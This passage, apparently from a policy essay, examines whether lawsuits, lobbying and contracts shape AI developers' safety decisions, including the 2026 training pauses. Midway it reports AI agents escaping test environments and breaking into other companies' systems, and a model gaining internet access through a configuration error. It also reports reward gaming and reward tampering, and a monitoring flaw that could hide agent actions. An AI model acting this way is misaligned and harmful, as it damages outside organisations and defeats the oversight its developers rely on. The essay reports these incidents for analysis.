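### How to tell the causes apart

One test of whether lawsuits caused these changes is whether companies that weren't sued also made them, and some did. In August 2025, two weeks after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train them to avoid such conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. Anthropic, which wasn't a defendant in the chatbot death suits and already barred under-age users, described new ways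 of spotting them in December 2025.

These changes suggest that a company doesn't have to be sued to act, but they don't show that liability was unimportant. Meta was about to face a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. If liability deters, a company should also react to its competitors' lawsuits, as medical device makers did in Galasso and Luo's study. Comparing companies that were and weren't sued can therefore underestimate the effect of liability.

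A better test would use legal changes that get little publicity. An insurer might stop covering a company's chatbot, or a court might make a technical ruling on who counts as a manufacturer, and either would change the company's expected payments. If the company then quickly changed the product, that would be good evidence that money mattered. Researchers could also look at precautions that affect lawsuits but not the company's image, such as how long it keeps safety records.

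Internal documents would help most, because they could show when the work began and which arguments persuaded managers. The little that has come out is mixed. The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off the list of subjects ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss, and told it to take care instead. If that is true, OpenAI loosened its rules four months after Garcia sued Character.AI, so a competitor's lawsuit hadn't made it more cautious. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that, two months after the Raines sued, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the company had set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was adding protections for teenagers while worrying about losing customers.

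More documents may emerge from the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco if any of them reaches trial. An email from before the lawsuit that proposed the same feature and gave a reason for rejecting it would be more informative than an executive's testimony, since an executive has good reason to say that the company acted out of concern for children.

### When the copying is easy to prove

Copyright suits don't have the same problem with attribution. If a developer downloads a pirated library, its own records show which books it took. The statute also sets the damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so authors don't have to prove how much money they lost.

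Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and authors sued it in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, for which Anthropic had faced statutory damages of between $360 million and about $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files.

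Anthropic had already changed how it got books before authors sued it. According to Judge Alsup's order, it became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired a former Google manager to obtain books, then spent many millions of dollars buying printed copies and scanning them. Authors had sued other AI developers in 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, so the legal risk was easy to see.

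Anthropic's switch from pirating books to buying them is some of the clearest evidence that expected liability changes a frontier developer's behaviour. A court record links the switch to legal risk, and buying books cost more than pirating them. The response was partial, because Anthropic kept the pirated files until the settlement. The switch may not have helped authors much, since Anthropic bought one copy of each book, often second-hand, and could still train on it.

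It is harder to tell whether other developers changed, because they keep their training data secret. Their largest legal question, fair use, is also still open. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers who say OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works were waiting for a ruling on fair use in November 2026. The US government has taken OpenAI's side, and a developer that expects to win has little reason to stop using such material.

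In September 2025, Disney demanded in a letter that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, and the company removed them without a lawsuit, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. But it ended open-ended chat for minors only after a year of litigation. It may have responded faster to Disney because Disney's claim was much easier to prove, but deleting some characters was also much easier than redesigning the product. The Wan family's complaint that OpenAI's rulebook protects copyright more firmly than medical safety calls for similar caution, because copied text is easier to define than dangerous advice.

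### From chatbot users to catastrophes

Lawsuits over chatbots seem to have helped make products safer for children, especially by speeding up changes and drawing attention to deaths. The evidence that damages had a separate effect is weaker, except in the case of pirated books. Chatbot injuries are also frequent and well documented, which is when deterrence should work best.

Suppose that alerts to parents cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent ten suits that would each have settled for $5 million. The developer has a reason to introduce the alerts because they save it $50 million in settlements, and a $1 billion cap on its liability for a disaster wouldn't change that. Such a cap would reduce what a developer pays only if lawmakers wrote it to cover many separate injuries and the total was very large, like Meta's $18 billion.

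The October suits do touch on larger risks. The states cite the summer's incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-ins, but that was two months before the eight states sued, so their suits didn't cause the pause.

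These claims could matter even without a catastrophe, because a state can sue over misleading statements about testing before anyone is hurt. But the easiest way to avoid such a suit is to promise less. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states rely on OpenAI's own admissions about the July break-in, so a developer that discovers a similar incident has one more reason not to disclose it.

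## Why AI developers paused or delayed models in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also paused some training or held back a model. These decisions are a better test of the deterrence premise than the chatbot changes, because they involved the newest models and made the companies lose time against their rivals.

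### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept it secret.

OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the models it meant to release. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models does.

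On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because early tests suggested the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy the company wrote for itself in 2023, required the slowdown. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which had been on hold since the break-in. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost.

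On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it closed before resuming on 1 October.

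OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

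During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. Google announced its next frontier model the day before the pause ended, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Both companies must have done most of the work earlier, so the launches don't show that they sped up to take advantage of the pause.

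### Anthropic's and Meta's delays

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations. An outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

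Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, that a model practises on.) By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says some environments were still waiting for review. In a later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't alerted it to misbehaviour this severe.

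Anthropic had also slowed down before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

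Meta said a misconfiguration during a test had let its Muse model break into another company in August. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can be trusted to act alone.

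On 30 November, Amodei announced the longest delay, postponing the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

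### The inquiries

Two official inquiries overlapped with these decisions. In early September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September the FTC confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The companies may therefore have known about it when they made their decisions that summer.

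| Decision | Trigger | Length | Legal threat at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Tests of its hacking ability | Up to about four weeks | FTC inquiry, not yet public; suits by families and Florida |
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The same |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and some training, announced 31 August | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | FTC inquiry, not yet public |
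| Meta delays a Muse model, mentioned in September | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | A settlement with the states over social media the month before |
| OpenAI pauses work on its best models, 20 September | A model reaches the internet | 11 days | Senate and FTC inquiries; suits by families and Florida |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | October release dropped | The same |
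| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | FTC inquiry; eight states' suits against OpenAI |

### Evidence that the companies were still racing

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

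Anthropic then voluntarily paused some training that summer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the policy, because the company stopped particular training environments, not development as a whole. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

Executives said they wanted to slow down together. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, though reaching agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Employees and some senior leaders of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter asked for preparations to slow down if necessary but didn't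 demand an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But he thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom".

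On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that uncertainty makes restraint harder to sustain.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't solve the problem. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, promising internal safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Audits might make each lab safer, but in Gan's model each lab still gains just as much from speeding up. If one lab alone slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

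Anthropic seems to have sped up during 2026. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the researchers attribute much of this to help from AI. A pause in one part of the work can therefore coincide with much faster progress overall.

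### What six weeks might cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, so six weeks would reduce it by about 4%. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and its market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion. If the model is right, the delay would have cost its shareholders about $50 billion.

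The delay would be very hard to justify as a way to avoid damages. With a $20 billion cap on liability, even preventing an accident that was certain to happen would save less than the delay cost, leaving lost business aside. Without a cap, Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most $1.3 trillion, so the delay would have to reduce the chance of a ruinous judgment by about four percentage points to break even. Amodei might believe that six weeks of safety work can reduce the risk of a catastrophe by that much, but a catastrophe that bad might also destroy the courts that would award damages.

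Investors don't seem to have thought the delay cost them $50 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $200 billion to its value. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and AI stocks were volatile, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any developer that slows down. It also suggests the model's estimate of what six weeks cost Anthropic may be too high, since the company could keep improving its existing models during the delay.

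### Fear of damages

OpenAI and Anthropic gave only safety and security reasons for their summer pauses. As with Character.AI, that doesn't rule out fear of lawsuits as a motive. Companies also have an interest in describing a pause as voluntary and expensive. The dates, the findings of outside reviewers and what each company chose to restrict are better evidence of why it paused than the reasons it gave.

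The summer's incidents don't seem to have threatened the companies with large damages. If each of the 100 organisations OpenAI notified had lost $1 million, which is an invented and probably generous figure, the losses would total $100 million, or about half a day's revenue at the rate Axios reported in September. A liability cap of $1 billion or more wouldn't have reduced that total, so we can't tell from these incidents what a cap would do.

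The companies might instead have feared the next accident. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might later break into a hospital network and cause billions of dollars of harm. But a company would take the same precautions whether it feared paying for that harm or simply wanted to prevent it, so we can't tell from its behaviour which motive mattered.

Disclosure is a better clue to whether liability affects developers' decisions. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage companies from looking for dangers in their own products. Yet Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs for its own failures and published what it found. Google's behavior fits the prediction better. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fear of bad publicity would explain the delay just as well as fear of lawsuits.

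Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should be responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, but that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety.

### Regulators and lost trust

There is more direct evidence that OpenAI cared about what officials and the public thought. It voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. In September, Altman said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. These statements are somewhat in tension, since maintaining public confidence is partly a business reason.

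The timing is less clear. OpenAI's August pause came before the Senate inquiry. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, its September pause began about five days before it published an account of the incident, so news coverage of that incident didn't cause the pause. But after a summer of bad publicity, the company could easily foresee how the news would look if it kept training.

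New federal rules were unlikely. President Trump said that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Developers had more reason to worry about state laws and the FTC.

Staff may have had more influence than officials. Former OpenAI researchers had issued widely shared warnings and other employees had resigned by the time Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects some recruits give this reason because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. But if Amodei is right, a developer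 can lose valuable researchers by being careless even if nobody sues it, and a cap on liability wouldn't change that.

### Concern for safety, or repairing a faulty process

The people who build the models seem to have been worried. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In the same article, Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said that researchers had found the problem to be more widespread than they first thought. Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected.

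Most of the pauses also had a practical purpose. A company can't safely keep training models that escape from its systems, and customers won't trust a model that ignores the limits they set. To test how much flawed training matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the publicly available models in Anthropic's simulated cyber tests behaved as badly. So the April freeze improved both the product and its safety, and Anthropic might have done it for profit alone.

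OpenAI had another practical reason to pause training in September. Astra was using so much computing power that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. A pause could free some of that power for paying customers, which would offset part of its cost. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this.

One of Anthropic's November measures was a promise to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, so that AI doesn't improve itself without human involvement. Lawsuits and routine repairs can't easily explain this promise, because nobody could sue Anthropic for skipping the wait and it doesn't fix a fault in any particular model. The most natural explanation is concern about losing control of AI, though the promise also helps Anthropic's reputation.

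The length of the wait shows how much competition still matters. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in this way, but Anthropic chose to wait only 14 days when acting alone.

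## What AI developers ask for and sign: lobbying, statutes and contracts

Developers' efforts to limit what victims can claim are arguably evidence that liability matters to them, whatever their executives say in public, because a company has little reason to lobby against a cost it ignores. Since 2024, developers have taken sides on several liability bills. They also limit their liability through customer contracts.

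### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a careless developer for damages and for a fine tied to the cost of training the model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

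Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them that August. The original bill let the attorney general seek fines before anyone was hurt, but the amended bill allowed fines only after harm or when a threat was imminent. Legislators also dropped a planned state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and told courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether the developer had been careful. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

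The companies objected to SB 1047 as a whole package, so their opposition doesn't show how much the damages bothered them. Its successor, SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is a better guide because it requires large developers to publish safety plans but doesn't make them liable for the harm their models cause. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that investors and trade groups had attacked SB 1047 over its liability provisions, and that the industry kept lobbying against SB 53, with different complaints, after those provisions were gone.

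### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) dealt almost entirely with liability for disasters. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, it would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

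A developer would have kept this protection if it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a report on the model, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could then no longer have won by proving ordinary carelessness, their main route today. The protection would also have been easy to earn. Complying with another state's similar safety law would have counted as complying with this one, so obeying SB 53 might have been enough.

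Unlike a cap, SB 3444 would have cut what a developer owed to zero once the harm was large enough. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of releasing an agent that destroys $50 billion of property, and a shutdown system would limit the damage to $900 million. The developer would owe $900 million with the system and nothing without it. Installing the system would therefore add $9 million a year to the developer's expected costs, on top of the price of the system itself. A court might find it reckless to leave the system out, but the victims would have to prove that. Victims in other states could probably still have sued in their own states.

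*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an April WIRED report that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its lobbyists called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a rival bill that would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This is a rare case of a developer supporting more liability, though Anthropic doesn't allow children to use its chatbot, so its competitors would have paid most of the cost.

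In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the company's explanation that it had backed the bill for contributing to a coordinated approach to safety and had been silent on the protection from lawsuits. That explanation is hard to accept because the bill required publication only as a condition of the protection, so without the protection there was almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

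The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both supporting SB 315, a later version of the rival bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

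OpenAI gave up the protection about a month after the public learned that the company supported it. Either the protection was worth little to OpenAI, or the bad publicity hurt the company more than the protection would have helped. Both explanations fit the view that developers respond more to reputation than to the threat of damages.

### Trading lawsuits for certification

Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose to join a private body that the government authorises and oversees. The body would check whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models couldn't sue the developer in tort. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on price and methods, with safeguards to stop developers from picking the laxest. They would examine the whole company rather than each model, because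 the models change almost every week.

Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, yet the proposal works only if developers will give something up to avoid it. Both can be true, because a company may want to avoid lawsuits even if the threat of them doesn't affect its safety work.

The trade could produce more precaution than liability alone. In the example where victims have a 20% chance of collecting, extra testing was worth $200 million a year to the developer, including $50 million from halving its expected damages. If a certifier required the testing and certification removed all liability, the developer would save the full $100 million of expected damages, so it would accept up to $250 million in testing costs. If the law already capped damages at $1 billion, it would accept only about $152 million, because Ball's certifiers would have little liability left to remove.

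This assumes that the certifier is strict. A lax one would remove the liability and get nothing in return. In the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbors that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. The protection may also give developers little reason to seek certification, since suits over customer misuse are already among the hardest to win.

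California came close to enacting a milder version. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence suit, so the presumption would have hurt mainly those with weak evidence.

The legislature removed the presumption before Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An audited developer gets no immunity but can show the audit to a jury, which can disregard it. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an approved auditor.

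### Federal proposals to override state law

The technology industry has asked Congress to replace the states' AI laws with one national standard. It lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, developers would have faced mandatory audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that the draft might also have blocked some state laws on child safety. In a letter quoted in Broadband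 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause to attack state laws in court.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would leave generally applicable law in place. That should include negligence and product liability, so families could keep suing over chatbots. A special liability statute such as the Rhode Island bill isn't generally applicable, but it would probably survive too because it falls outside those three areas.

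In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a broad override unlikely. None of these override clauses would cap damages. They mainly concern the cost of complying with many sets of rules, so the industry's support for them is weak evidence of how much it fears lawsuits.

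### Terms of service and business contracts

Developers can limit what their customers can claim by contract, without legislation. In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms limited its total liability to $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. Anthropic's terms were similar but counted six months of payments. OpenAI also required most disputes to go to private arbitration, and cited its terms in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit.

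Courts often refuse to enforce contractual limits on liability when a product has injured or killed someone. These limits also don't bind third parties, such as a hospital that isn't a customer.

AI developers' contracts with business customers have usually limited what each side can claim from the other to about a year's fees. Suppose a clinic pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model that gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient wins $5 million from the clinic. Under such a contract, the clinic can recover only about $200,000 from the developer. In Tsoy's model, shifting liability this way doesn't affect safety because the two companies are assumed to bargain over safety. A small clinic can't negotiate how a frontier developer trains its models, so these contracts may well weaken the developer's incentive to make them safe.

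Copyright is the main exception. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright suits over its models' output. Customers had been reluctant to buy without that promise, and the developers could estimate the cost. Microsoft's promise covered only customers who used the safety filters built into its products. The companies made no comparable general promise to cover people injured by a model's advice or attacked by its agents.

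### Lobbying and safety decisions

Lobbying for liability caps shows that liability affects developers' profits, but not that it affects their safety work, because lobbying is much cheaper than most precautions. In the example with a 20% chance of payment, a $1 billion cap saves the developer $98 million a year in expected damages. Spending $2 million on lobbyists is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the cap by a little over two percentage points, even if the cap lasts only a year. But the cap changes the developer's decision about testing only if the cost of testing falls within a narrow range, and not at all if testing means a costly delay in the race.

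SB 3444 counts against Ball's claim that managers disregard the cost of extreme events, because the bill applied only to disasters and someone at OpenAI thought it worth supporting. But a company's lobbyists don't usually decide how long to test a model. BP's lawyers surely knew what a large spill could cost, and the engineers on the Macondo well took shortcuts anyway.

What developers have asked for instead of liability is more revealing. In 2024 Anthropic wanted California to punish companies after a disaster and not to police them beforehand. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 accepted mandatory government tests of the most capable models, but said that the testers shouldn't be able to block a release. Both companies preferred a possible bill later to a possible delay now, as Trout's account of the race would predict. (Amodei has since asked for a law that would impose some delays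 on every developer.)

Lobbying is better evidence about conduct when companies say what they'll do if they lose. In the 1950s, American reactor manufacturers, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate, told Congress that they wouldn't go ahead without a limit on their liability, and the Price-Anderson Act followed. On 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a milder threat, warning that some services might leave states whose rules were too hard to follow, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The reactor companies' threat would be less believable from frontier developers, because they have spent years building more powerful models without any cap on their liability.
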